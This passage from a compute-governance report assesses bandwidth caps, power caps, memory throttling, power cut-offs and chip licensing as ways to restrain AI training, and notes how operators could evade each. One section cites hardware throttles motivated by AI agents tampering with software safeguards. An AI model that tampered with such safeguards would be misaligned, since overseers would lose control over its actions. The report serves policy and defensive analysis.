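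|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | Exchange every 500 steps | 150 million | 500× | Small loss of quality |
| OpenDiLoCo | Exchange every 125 steps | 1.1 billion | 125× | Slight loss, larger at 500 steps |
| CocktailSGD | Compressed updates | Up to 20 billion | 117× | No loss, but only when adapting a finished model |
| INTELLECT-1 | Exchange every 100 steps, in 8-bit numbers | 10 billion | 400× | Similar to a centrally trained model with the same computing |
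| Covenant-72B | Exchange every 30 steps, compressed 146× | 72 billion | About 4,400× | Beat Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, on one knowledge test |
| Orion-100B | Intermediate results compressed 64× | 100 billion | 64× | About 65% of data-centre speed; too short to judge quality |

Covenant-72B is the most worrying result for a bandwidth limit. Its participants computed for about 20 minutes between exchanges and communicated for 70 seconds. It reduced communication about 4,400-fold compared with sending 32-bit numbers, or about 2,200-fold compared with the 16-bit numbers in Scher and Thiergart's calculation. Scher and Thiergart had assumed a 10,000-fold reduction by multiplying results from separate experiments on smaller models, and a real training run has now come within a factor of five of that figure.

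The loss of quality grows with the number of participants. According to Epoch AI, going from one DiLoCo participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5, and it extrapolates this to a factor of six for 10,000 participants. Meta's 16,000 H100s would form 125 pods of 128, for which the same trend gives a factor of about 2.6. Needing about 2.6 times as much computing for the same result would be expensive, but the increase is far less than the 100-fold slowdown that the limit is supposed to cause. The trend comes from much smaller models, so the true penalty could be quite different.

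### How far training over the internet has got

As of late 2026, Covenant-72B appears to be the largest model trained at length over ordinary internet links. About 20 participants contributed at a time, each with eight B200 accelerators. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* judged the model comparable to a standard language model of 2023 or 2024.

Two models larger than Covenant-72B come with qualifications. Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B on 48 A100s in five American data centres, with typical upload speeds of 856 megabits per second. It stopped the run after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what INTELLECT-1 processed, and Cruz presents the run as a test of the system. 0G lists 107 billion weights and a 357-fold gain in communication efficiency for its method, DiLoCoX, but describes DiLoCoX as a general training framework, whereas Covenant-72B was a single finished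 run. Pluralis trained a much smaller model, with 7.5 billion weights, on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest conventional ones. But the computing used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, which Epoch AI doubts. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, might reach 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably will not reach the frontier this decade.

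The obstacle in that forecast is the supply of chips, and Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth will not limit the size of these runs any time soon. But the operator that a bandwidth limit is meant to restrain may already own tens of thousands of accelerators. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, which runs across several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community. Decentralised projects struggle to gather enough chips, but a company with many capped pods could copy the methods they develop.

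Large companies also have commercial reasons to improve these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest version as a way to train across distant data centres with less bandwidth and to cope better with hardware failures. A treaty that restricted bandwidth would therefore have to account for techniques that companies had already developed for their own use.

### How DeepSeek adapted to slower links

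The American export rules of October 2022 restricted powerful accelerators only if their connections to other chips also reached 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market whose connection to other chips, NVLink, ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 explains how the company used bandwidth efficiently when training V3. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its 671 billion weights are divided into many "experts", and it uses only about 37 billion weights for any one token. A token's experts may be on different servers, so tokens have to be sent between servers. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 computing blocks to manage the traffic, and scheduled the work so that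 communication and computing overlapped. It also avoided tensor parallelism, which depends heavily on NVLink. The main training run took less than two months.

The United States had dropped the bandwidth test by then. Its revised rules of October 2023 covered the H800 because of the chip's computing power alone.

This case shows that a competent developer can adapt its model and software to slower links within a product generation, but not that developers could adapt to a cap like Fixed Set. The H800's NVLink lost a little over half its speed, and the network between servers still gave each chip about 50 gigabytes per second. All the chips in a pod with an outer limit of 1 gigabyte per second would share far less bandwidth than each H800 had between servers.

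### Smaller pods, less memory, slower progress

A bandwidth limit has no effect on training inside a pod, and a pod need not be very large to train a capable model. In August 2026, the open-research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion per token. The plan was for about three months of training on 18 trillion tokens (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). The run uses 11 NVL72 racks, or 792 accelerators, and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, according to a Chinese news article (虎嗅网, 2026, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*). That is about a quarter of the EU's computation threshold for extra duties. At the same efficiency, a single pod of 256 such chips would need about nine months for this run, and a pod of 128 about a year and a half, with no outside traffic.

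Smaller pods would make such runs take even longer, and operators would have to combine more pods, which makes DiLoCo less efficient. But smaller pods would also make inference less efficient. Scher and Thiergart note that about ten chips can hold a large model, though larger pods, perhaps of 128 chips, serve it more efficiently.

The limit must also be lower for smaller pods. Covenant-72B's updates are about 2 gigabytes after compression and would take 4.4 hours to send at 1 megabit per second. One of its eight-chip participants, computing for 20 minutes between exchanges, would train about 14 times slower than without the limit. A 128-chip pod could do the same computing in little more than a minute but would wait just as long for each exchange, so it would train about 200 times slower. Giving every pod the same limit would therefore favour an operator with many small pods.

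Limiting a pod's memory would also restrict DiLoCo, because every participant must hold a complete copy of the model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight, its gradient and the running averages that guide its changes, so a model with 405 billion weights would need about 6.5 terabytes. A pod of 128 H100s has over 10 terabytes, but a pod of 32 has only about 2.6 and could train a model of at most 160 billion weights. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists memory thresholds for clusters among the countermeasures to illicit distributed training, along with lower computing thresholds, chip tracking and whistleblowing.

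An operator could get around a memory limit by splitting the model between pods, as Orion-100B did, with one accelerator for each of its 16 stages. But pods that share a model must exchange intermediate results for every token and cannot wait 500 steps to send them. Orion did this over connections of several hundred megabits per second. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a limit of 1 megabit per second would make a pipeline extremely slow, even with better compression than Orion's. A memory limit and a bandwidth limit therefore work much better together than either does alone.

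The limit would have to cover every route out of the pod. Earlier researchers trained models with a billion weights over connections of 500 megabits per second. Scher and Thiergart compare that speed to a 5G phone's and suggest that a pod might need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, to stop an operator from adding a hidden wireless link.

Changes in how companies train models could matter more than any of these details. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, and only text has to leave the pod. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights trained this way, used four times as much computing for generation as for training. The pods still need updated weights from time to time. Sending all 64 gigabytes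 of them at 1 megabit per second takes six days, so a strict limit would still slow training, but an operator could compress the changes or wait for the next period of high bandwidth. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits can restrain reinforcement learning, or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's weights.

A limit that only delays training may still be worth having. A 100-fold slowdown would stretch a three-month run to 25 years, which amounts to a ban. At tenfold, the run would take two and a half years. That would keep an operator well behind its competitors, but only as long as they obeyed the same limit or stayed ahead for other reasons. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing needed in the meantime.

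Governments could also rely less on bandwidth limits. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports the view of two compute governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, that only around a dozen companies own data centres capable of training frontier models, even across several sites. Monitoring so few owners is manageable, wherever they put their chips. This is a good argument for tracking ownership, but tracking offers little help against an owner who has decided to break the rules.

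### The missing threshold

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes Fixed Set among the tools for pausing dangerous training. But Ansari quotes the paper as warning that Fixed Set's "long-term utility is increasingly questionable" because distributed training is improving quickly. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing.

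Scher and Thiergart call their bandwidth limit illustrative and derive it from text inference on one model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin based theirs on four accelerators and did not test scientific work such as weather simulation. Such simulations split a region among many chips, which must exchange data about their shared borders at every time step, so a limit near 1 megabit per second would probably severely slow any simulation that needed more than one pod. Exempting these simulations would require a way to distinguish them from disguised training runs, which is the kind of judgement a simple traffic cap was meant to avoid.

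## What does limiting power or speed do to AI work?

A limit on a chip's power or speed can affect work that stays inside one pod, which a bandwidth limit cannot. Data-centre accelerators already support a power cap, a maximum number of watts that the chip meets by slowing down, so this control would be quick to introduce. But it is weak, because halving a chip's power usually leaves it with 55% to 80% of its speed, and some of the work of running a finished model barely slows.

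### How a chip meets a power cap

A chip's circuits advance one step with every tick of its clock. The H200, which combines the H100's processor with faster memory, runs at up to 1,980 million ticks per second (1,980 MHz) and has a rated power of 700 watts. Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so every clock speed requires a certain minimum voltage. To stay under a cap, the chip adjusts the two together in a continuous loop:

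1. Sensors on the board measure the incoming current and voltage, which multiply to give the power.
2. Firmware compares the average over a short period with the cap.
3. If the power is too high, the firmware lowers the clock speed and then the voltage.
4. When there is room under the cap again, it raises the voltage and then the clock speed.

A chip that already draws less than the cap carries on as before.

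The operator's staff usually set the power cap through the driver, the software on the host processor that manages the accelerator. On many servers, the baseboard management controller can also set it. The voltage regulators on the board supply the chip's power but do not control its clock. If a regulator held back current without the clock also slowing, the voltage would sag and the chip would make errors or crash, so a limit there would stop the chip's work rather than slow it. The same is true of the rack's power supplies and the building's circuit breakers. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) notes that the H100 and Intel's Gaudi 2 accept caps only for single chips, not for a whole rack whose chips could share one power allowance.

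The operator controls all of these. A cap that binds the operator would have to be built into firmware that rejects a higher setting without a regulator's signature, or into new circuits on the chip.

### Half the power, four-fifths of the speed

The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

P ≈ C · V² · f

where C is the capacitance that the circuits charge and discharge on each tick, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Each charge takes energy in proportion to C · V², and the circuits repeat it f times per second.

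Power is proportional to V²f, so if voltage falls in proportion to frequency, power varies with f³ and speed varies with the cube root of power. At half power, the chip runs at about 79% of full speed. The operator can make up the difference by using 1/0.79 = 1.26 times as many chips, which together use only 63% as much electricity as the original fleet.

| Power per chip | Speed per chip | Chips needed for the original total speed | Electricity for the whole fleet |
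|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 1.10× | 83% |
| 50% | 79% | 1.26× | 63% |
| 25% | 63% | 1.59× | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 2.15× | 22% |

Some operators might choose such a cap voluntarily. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (Colangelo, Dawson et al., 2026) describes the supply of power as a primary bottleneck for new AI data centres. A company with a fixed supply of electricity could run twice as many chips at half power and get about 1.6 times as much computing from it. The cap costs that company only the price of the extra chips. It is a greater burden on an operator that cannot buy more chips, for instance because of export controls.

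### Where the rule breaks down

The formula covers only the power used for switching. A chip also leaks some current whenever it is on, and its memory and communication links draw power that does not fall with the processor's clock. If these take a constant 150 of a chip's 700 watts, a cap of 350 watts leaves 200 of the original 550 watts for switching. The speed then falls to 71%, instead of the 79% found by applying the formula to the chip's total power. A cap of 200 watts leaves only 50 watts for switching, and the speed falls to 45% instead of 66%.

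Voltage also has a minimum, below which the circuits stop working reliably. Once the chip reaches it, only the clock speed can fall, and switching power falls no faster than speed. Deep power caps can therefore slow a chip severely, even though mild ones have little effect. If the chip in this example reached its minimum voltage at 60% of full speed, the 200-watt cap would reduce it to about 25% of full speed.

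The constant part of the power draw can be large. When Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026, *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*) reduced an H200's clock speed fivefold while it was generating text, its power draw fell by a factor of only about 1.5.

The best evidence on training comes from Colangelo and colleagues, who work for Emerald AI, which makes power-management software for data centres. They trained four models with 21 to 71 billion weights on up to 32 H200s, in 131 half-hour runs with power caps between 200 and 700 watts. For each job, they divided the percentage cut in power by the percentage loss of speed and averaged the result over the caps. The cube-root rule would give 2.4 at half power, because it predicts that halving power reduces speed by 21%. The measured averages ranged from 1.10 to 2.67.

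Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, had a median ratio of 1.27. At that ratio, halving the power reduces speed by about 39%, almost twice the loss predicted by the rule. This estimate is rough because the ratio averages results from mild and severe power caps. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1.43 in ordinary training and 2.10 when Colangelo and colleagues adapted a finished model. A smaller set of tests on H100s gave similar figures.

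A cap therefore restrains large training runs more than the textbook formula suggests, but still not much. At half power, a dense model that would otherwise take three months to train would take about five, or the operator could use 64% more chips and finish on time. In ordinary training, groups of chips wait for each other after every step, so capping a few chips would slow the whole run until the operator removed them.

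A power cap lowers the clock speed of the computing circuits but not of the memory, so it slows work that depends mainly on arithmetic more than work that mostly waits for memory. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) tested both extremes in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*. When H100s and H200s multiplied large matrices, each additional 100 watts between 500 and 700 increased speed by only about 10%, so a 500-watt cap reduced performance by less than a fifth. In a test that mainly moved data, the H100 kept its full memory bandwidth even at 200 watts.

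Two of their other findings complicate regulation. In the memory test, the H200 drew about 250 watts under a 200-watt cap, even though it had slowed its clock to 345 MHz, the lowest speed they observed. Power use also depended on the numbers being processed, differing by up to 100 watts between random and constant data. A regulator therefore cannot convert a limit in watts into a fixed number of operations per second.

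### Why text generation hardly slows

A language model answers a question in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip fetches the model's weights from memory again for every token. The chip does little arithmetic with each weight it fetches, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model generates tokens.

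Ma and colleagues measured decode on an H200 with several models of about 4 billion weights. The chip drew only 147 to 292 watts when it wrote a single text of up to 32,000 tokens, or up to 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. In these cases, any power cap from 280 to 700 watts changed the speed by less than 3%. Fixing the clock at 780 MHz, about 39% of its maximum, typically reduced speed by around 1% when the texts were 1,000 tokens long. Power caps had a larger effect only when the chip wrote many long texts at once, with the 280-watt cap reducing speed by up to 44%.

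These results probably understate the effect on a well-run commercial service, because the models were small and the chip spent more than half the time in the 1,000-token tests idle, waiting for the host's next command. But *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* also reports no loss of decode speed on the H100 or Gaudi 2 when capped at 400 watts.

Lowering a power cap further can slow a chip abruptly. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests of Blackwell-generation cards that drew about 420 watts each while answering one request. They produced about 48 tokens per second with a cap of 600, 500 or 400 watts. A 300-watt cap, less than 30% below the 420 watts they drew, cut their speed by a factor of 3.1. A regulator who wanted to use this effect would have to find the threshold for each type of chip and workload, and test again whenever the software changed.

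The operator can also do more work per watt by answering more requests together, because each fetch of the weights then serves all of them. In Ma and colleagues' tests, processing 32 texts at a time instead of one reduced the energy per token more than 20-fold. An operator who had been serving requests in small groups could make up for a strict cap by using larger ones, though each user might wait longer.

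### Slowing the memory instead

If memory access limits the speed of decode, restricting that access should slow work that a power cap doesn't. Ma and Forzani (2026) of Princeton University simulated such controls with two colleagues in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They were mainly worried that AI agents with broad access to the computers they run on might tamper with software safeguards. They wanted a control built into the chip's circuits that no program could access and that an authority could apply gradually when it was unsure how serious a threat was.

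The experiments used Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, configured to resemble the A100, Nvidia's data-centre accelerator from 2020. The workloads were the matrix multiplications and attention calculations that make up most of the computation in running three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. In the detailed tests, one matrix multiplication represented prefill and another represented decode.

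They chose four of the ten controls they compared. Three act on the L2 cache, a store on the chip that all the computing blocks share so that they don't have to fetch the same data from main memory again. The fourth acts on shared memory, a smaller and faster store inside each computing block. Shared memory has 32 banks that can normally all respond at once. The table shows how much each control reduced speed when it cut the resource to one-eighth or, for latency, made the delay eight times as long.

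| Control | What it does | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Extra one-bit storage circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Keeps new data out of part of the cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 latency | Holds every request for additional ticks | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 bandwidth | Limits how often the cache can reply | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory ports | Lets fewer banks respond at once | 63% | 17% | None |

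Shrinking the cache slows prefill, which uses the same data many times, because the chip must keep fetching that data again. Longer delays in fetching data hardly affect prefill, since the chip has plenty of other work to do while it waits. Decode reuses little cached data, so a smaller cache barely slows it, but longer delays do because the chip has too little other work to do while it waits.

An authority that wanted to slow a whole AI service would therefore need at least two of these controls. The more requests a chip decodes together, the more its work resembles prefill. When Ma and Forzani varied the size of the matrix multiplication, the latency control worked at small sizes and the other three worked at large ones. The changeover came at roughly 512 to 1,024 tokens processed together. If the authority set only one control, the operator could partly escape it by changing how many requests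 each chip handled at once.

Slowing the clocks also worked. Running the chip's internal network at one-eighth speed reduced prefill performance by 87% and decode performance by 59%, while slowing the main memory's clock reduced them by 60% and 68%. Ma and Forzani set these controls aside because they affect other kinds of software too broadly. But lowering the memory clock could strengthen a power cap. Today's caps don't change that clock, and a cap that also lowered it would slow decode much more.

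#### Cost and response time

Ten thousand one-bit storage circuits would be a negligible addition to the A100, which has 54 billion transistors, and all four controls reuse familiar designs. The L2 size control, for example, resembles a feature that Intel processors use to divide a cache between programs. Getting the controls into the leading designs would be the slow part, as with any change to the accelerator's own die.

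Each control changes its setting in a single tick, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. In the prefill tests, this took about 5,000 ticks for the shared-memory ports and 5,000 to 7,000 for L2 bandwidth. L2 size took about 80,000, because data already in the closed part of the cache stays usable until other data replaces it. The paper converts this to about 50 milliseconds on an A100 running at 1,410 MHz, but the correct figure is about 57 microseconds (80,000 ticks divided by 1.41 billion ticks per second). Checking the cryptographic signature on the order to slow down would probably take longer than slowing the chip.

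#### Combining two of the controls

Ma and Forzani also applied the controls in pairs, each at the level that roughly halved performance by itself. If the two controls acted independently, about a quarter of the original performance would remain. Most pairs left more than that, because the tighter bottleneck hides much of the other's effect. For example, if the chip is already waiting for the cache, slowing main memory too may make little difference.

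In a few pairs of limits, each limit amplified the other's effect. In prefill, a smaller L2 cache combined with slower main memory reduced performance more than their separate effects would suggest, because the smaller cache sends more requests to main memory just as it becomes slower. In decode, the same happened with a slower memory clock and a narrower connection to memory. None of the amplifying pairs described combines two of the four chosen controls, so the practical value of this result is unclear.

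They score these effects as log(P_ab · P_base / (P_a · P_b)), where a and b are the two controls and P is supposed to be performance. They treat a positive score as amplification, which is correct only if P is running time.

#### What the simulation leaves open

The controls would be more acceptable if they slowed AI but not other work. Five of six sample programs for scientific computing, graphics and data conversion slowed much less than the language-model calculations. The exception was a simulation that relied on shared memory. Switching off computing blocks, however, slowed nearly everything. Six samples on default settings are weak evidence, and scientific software that multiplies large matrices would presumably slow as much as prefill does.

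Ma and Forzani did not test training, but it consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so the controls that slow prefill would probably slow it too. They argue that an operator could gain little by rewriting its software, because the programs they tested already adapt to the available hardware. This argument is less convincing over months, because a developer facing a permanently smaller cache could also redesign its model, as DeepSeek did for the H800's slower links.

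Ma and Forzani's result depends on the assumption that nobody can alter the chip's circuits and no software can reach the controls, though they allow that a human adversary may have physical access to the chip. This assumption is reasonable for an AI agent confined to software, but it leaves out the hardest part of defending against a state with its own chip laboratory.

### Cutting power to the building

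An authority could limit the electricity that reaches the chips without modifying the chips themselves. This limit would apply to every accelerator in the building, including old ones without special hardware.

Data centres can reduce their power quickly and precisely, as Emerald AI showed in Phoenix, Arizona. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial on 256 A100s in an Oracle data centre. On 1 and 3 May 2025, when local electricity demand was high, software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours. Each job was labelled with the slowdown its user would accept: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. On 1 May, the software used no power caps, but paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. On 3 May, it combined power caps with pausing some jobs. Every job stayed within its slowdown limit.

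A later trial in London cut power faster. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran 96 Blackwell Ultra accelerators for five days while the grid company and a research institute sent requests to reduce power. Given no warning, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, it cut power by 40% in about a minute. It sustained reductions of 10–40% for two to ten hours while the most important jobs ran at nearly full speed.

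That last result is good for customers but bad for enforcement, because the operator's software selected which jobs to slow and protected those with the highest priority. If a regulator reduced a site's power by 30% to hold back a forbidden training run, the operator could pause everything else and let the run continue at full speed. The operator could also move work to another site. In an American test, Williams and colleagues moved 10% of a model's live requests from Virginia to Illinois when the Virginia grid was under strain. A partial power cut is certain to slow the forbidden work only if it leaves the site with less power than that work needs.

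A complete cut-off leaves no such choice, and Texas has already given utilities a legal basis for one. Utility Dive reported that under Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, data centres and other large, non-critical consumers on the state's main transmission grid must accept cuts during "firm load shed". This is the emergency step in which a grid operator cuts off customers to prevent a wider blackout. The law requires utilities to plan for these cuts and to install any necessary equipment before a new customer is connected, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Texas took the same approach in July 2026, when it approved a data centre next to a wind farm on condition that the data centre could reduce its load rapidly in an emergency, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026).

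The law also created a voluntary programme for sites of at least 75 megawatts, which get a day's notice before they have to cut their power use, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. At 1,200 watts each, 75 megawatts could supply at most 62,500 Blackwell accelerators, and fewer after accounting for cooling and other equipment. The switches Texas wants for its grid will therefore cover the kind of site where companies train large models. These provisions don't let anyone use the switches to enforce rules on AI.

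#### Generators on the site

The Texas law also shows how a data centre could get around a power cut-off. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, once the grid operator has used nearly all its other reserves, it can require a large customer with backup generators to either start them or reduce its load. Both options relieve the grid equally, but a data centre that switches to its own generators continues computing, which is a problem if the aim is to stop the chips.

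The provision applies to generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand, according to a University of Texas summary by COMPASS (2025). If the operator spread half the site's power evenly over all the accelerators, they would retain about 79% of their speed by the cube-root rule, or about 61% based on the measurements of dense training. If the generators could supply the whole site, a grid cut-off would have no effect until the fuel ran out.

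An authority could respond by also controlling the fuel supply or placing a switch between the generators and the racks. The switch would be inside the operator's building, so it would need the same protection against tampering as a control on the chip. Cutting off grid power is also useless against a state that runs its own power stations.

When a power cut-off works, it stops everything in the building, including storage, cooling and unrelated customers' jobs. A training run has to restart from its last saved copy once the power returns.

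### Slowing compared with stopping

As long as a chip keeps some of its speed, an operator can compensate by using more chips or taking more time. For each main result, the table shows how many chips would restore the original output.

| Control | Type of work | Speed left | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half power, by the cube-root rule | Any that depends on the clock | 79% | 1.3× |
| Half power, from measured averages | Training a dense model | About 61% | 1.6× |
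| 280-watt cap on an H200 | Writing many long texts at once, worst case | 56% | 1.8× |
| 300-watt cap on Blackwell cards | Answering one request | 32% | 3.1× |
| L2 cache at one-eighth of its size | Prefill | 20% | 5× |
| L2 latency eight times as long | Decode | 20% | 5× |
| Speed limit of 1% | Any | 1% | 100× |
| Complete stop | Any | 0% | No number is enough |

None of the power caps or memory controls comes close to the 100-fold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart wanted from a bandwidth limit. Lowering the clock can't achieve it either, because 1% of the H200's top speed is about 20 MHz, far below the 345 MHz at which the chip levelled off in Ujeniya and colleagues' tests. A control could instead pause the chip for 99 milliseconds out of every 100. This would slow arithmetic and memory traffic in exact proportion to the time lost, so its effect would be easier to predict than that of any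 power cap. It might be the simplest way to carry out the drop to 1% that RAND proposed for expired licences.

How much a slowdown helps depends on the danger. Ma and Forzani argue that an AI system's capability depends on both the quality and the speed of its output, so an operator whose chips slow down must either wait longer or switch to a weaker model. The slowdown matters for an AI agent that has to break into a network before the defenders react, or for a service with millions of users. It matters much less when a single answer could do harm. At a fifth of the speed, instructions for making a weapon take five minutes to write instead of one, but they are just as dangerous. If a rule limits the size of a training run, slowing the chips only delays when the run crosses the limit.

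Slowing the chips is better than cutting their power when the authority may be wrong. Suppose a faulty measurement suggests that a training run has broken a rule, and the authority needs a day to find the mistake. At half speed, the operator loses half a day of work, and the chips keep everything in their memory. If the power is cut, the operator loses the full day plus all the work since the last saved copy. An operator would probably accept a more sensitive trigger if a false alarm only slowed the work. But a company with enough spare chips could use them to keep training at the original pace during the investigation, so the authority can rely on a slowdown to delay the run only if it knows how many accelerators the operator has.

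## How can a chip be made to stop when permission is not renewed?

The usual proposal is to let a chip run only under a signed licence that covers a set amount of work. If the licence runs out and nobody renews it, the chip stops or becomes very slow.

### Why an "off" signal is not enough

A remote off-switch works only if its message reaches the chip. An operator who expects the message can block it by unplugging the network cable or keeping the machine in a room that blocks radio signals. If smugglers have moved the chip, the authority may not know where to send the message. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) concludes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place.

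On some trains, the driver has to keep pressing a pedal, called a dead man's switch, or the brakes come on. A chip with such a switch runs only while it keeps receiving permission, so isolating it guarantees that it will stop. Castro (2024), who opposes the idea, gives an example of its purpose in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*. If Nvidia sold 10,000 GPUs to an Indian company and that company resold them to a Chinese firm, Nvidia or the US government could refuse further licences, and the GPUs would become useless wherever they were.

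A chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken connection, so a network failure that lasts too long will also stop a law-abiding operator's chips. If somebody destroyed every copy of the authority's signing key, no chip could ever get another licence, so Petrie wants encrypted backups of the key in several countries or regions. A dead man's switch also takes longer to stop a chip than a stop signal that gets through, because the chip keeps running until it has used up its existing permission.

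### One renewal, from random number to countdown

The operator carries every message between the chip and the authority, and could record a valid licence and feed it to the chip again. Petrie's 2025 design prevents this with a nonce, a number that the chip uses only once. Small circuits called security blocks are spread across the chip, and each one controls a piece of the chip's ordinary machinery. A renewal works as follows:

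1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the machinery it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, the nonce, from tiny irregularities in the timing of a loop of logic gates.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks. The operator sends them to the authority.
4. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The signed message is the licence.
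5. The block checks the signature against the authority's public key and checks that the licence matches its own nonce.
6. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance and turns on its piece of machinery.
7. Every operation of that machinery reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block turns it off again.

Nothing outside the block needs to be secure. If the operator alters a nonce or a licence in transit, the block rejects the licence. The manufacturer builds the public key into the block's wiring. Stealing this key would not help anyone forge a licence, because a public key can only check signatures.

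An old licence would work again only if the block happened to repeat an earlier nonce. Petrie puts the chance at about 10⁻²⁵, based on 36 trillion past licences. But the paper's inputs (1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for five years) give 3.65 trillion licences and a chance of about 10⁻²⁶. The 36 trillion figure would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, which Petrie uses elsewhere. The risk is negligible in either case.

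Each block counts only its own operations, so the operator has to renew before the busiest block uses up its allowance. A power failure resets every allowance to zero, so the whole site needs new licences before it can resume work.

### From one check to thousands

RAND's 2024 working paper called its version of this idea offline licensing. James Petrie, who also led the flexHEG reports, then worked out two detailed designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the first, and the second is the embedded off-switch. FlexHEG includes a related rule, under which the guarantee processor blocks the accelerator unless the operator regularly installs new firmware.

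| Design | Where the check takes place | What uses up the permission | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's offline licensing | In the GPU | Calculations | The GPU drops to 1% of its performance |
| Petrie's 2024 design | In the chip's existing firmware | Clock cycles | The chip halts |
| Petrie's 2025 design | In thousands of circuits across the chip | Operations in each block | Each block halts its piece of the chip |
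| FlexHEG's update rule | In the guarantee processor | Time, for example three months | The chip halts, or falls back to a basic set of rules |

Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for its operations, instructions and data traffic, which engineers could adapt for licensing. Slowing a chip to 1% of full speed would end most commercial uses of it but, unlike a full stop, might not contain the largest operators. Suppose a company had 100,000 accelerators with expired licences, each able to sustain about 630 trillion operations per second at full speed, as B200s did in Asad and Grunseid's training tests. At 1% of that speed, the fleet could still perform 10²⁵ operations in about six months, if the training software scaled well to so many slow chips.

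#### The firmware version

Petrie's 2024 design is meant to be deployed quickly. The authority issues small licence files, each containing a chip number, a number of allowed clock cycles and a serial number. When the chip starts up or uses up a licence, the firmware searches its memory for a file with a valid signature, the right chip number and a serial number higher than any it has used before. If it finds one, it records the serial number, adds the allowed cycles to its meter and lets the chip run. Otherwise, it requests a new file and keeps the chip from computing.

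To stop when permission is not renewed, the chip needs three security features: a check that its firmware comes from the manufacturer, protection against loading older firmware that lacks the licensing code, and some memory that the operator cannot rewrite. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, though it is unclear how much of the protected memory is free. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that both new chips and those already sold could have the system within a year. The task seemed simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its gaming cards in 2021, because the firmware would not need to detect what kind of work the chip was doing.

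This design relies on a single check for the whole chip, so anyone who bypasses it can use the entire accelerator.

#### The embedded version

Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of independent ones. Each security block does a simple job that the chip needs. A block might add numbers, or route data by reading the first bit of an address and sending the data left for a 0 and right for a 1. If many blocks stop working, the chip's results are worthless. Using the chip without a licence would require defeating most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry around them.

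The blocks are small enough for a chip to hold thousands of them. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds as few as 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

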